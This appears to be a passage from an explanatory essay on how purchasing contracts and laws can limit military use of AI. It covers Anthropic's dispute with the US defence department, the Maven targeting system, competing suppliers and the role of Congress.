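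A supplier in this position also has reason not to ask questions. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. This criticism stemmed from a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software company, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The military was best placed to find out what happened in the Minab case, since it controlled the system and could question the officers. Even its records may not be enough to determine whether an officer would have chosen the same target without Maven, but an independent investigator with access to those records could compare what Maven suggested with what the officers checked. Outsiders can see bombed buildings and any purchase contracts that governments publish. In the Minab case, neither showed how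 much the software had contributed, so an outsider could not have told whether the military had kept to a contractual limit on Claude.

### When purchasing rules limit what AI can do

The military still had access to advanced AI after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Maven has a similar history. Google worked on an early version, but after thousands of its employees protested, it said in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

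A company's limits on how the military uses its AI restrain the military only if no other supplier offers something as good, or if every capable supplier insists on the same limits. One company can be clearly ahead for a while, but suppliers are unlikely to all hold to the same limits when one that refuses a contract loses it to a competitor. Even if American companies did agree, they could not stop an army from downloading an open-weight model.

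Excluding a supplier is just as narrow. The government's lawyers pointed out in court that Anthropic's value had risen since the ban, but Lin replied that her earlier order had suspended the measures. She also accepted evidence that restoring them would cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. That loss might slow Anthropic's research, but it would result from a dispute over contract terms, regardless of how safe the models were. Rivals with similar models would gain the business.

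Buyers have much more influence over products that only they buy. Hardly anyone except a government wants an autonomous missile, so if the defence department won't pay for one, American companies have little reason to build it. The early review under Directive 3000.09 can stop such a project before it produces a weapon. Governments have less influence over general-purpose models, because banks, hospitals and software firms pay for them too. Heron is finished before the ministry signs a contract, and its developer would have trained it without the ministry's money.

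Some purchasing conditions may spread beyond the government. A supplier that builds an audit trail for the GSA may find it cheaper to give every customer the same feature. This is plausible for record-keeping, which many businesses want anyway, but less so for limits that other customers would pay to avoid.

Unlike a seller's rules, a buyer's own rules apply whichever company wins the contract. But the buyer can change them, as Hegseth did with a single memo. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, "all lawful uses" would exclude autonomous killing and mass surveillance for every supplier, and a new defence secretary could not permit those uses alone. Someone outside the department would still need access to its records to find out whether it obeyed the law.
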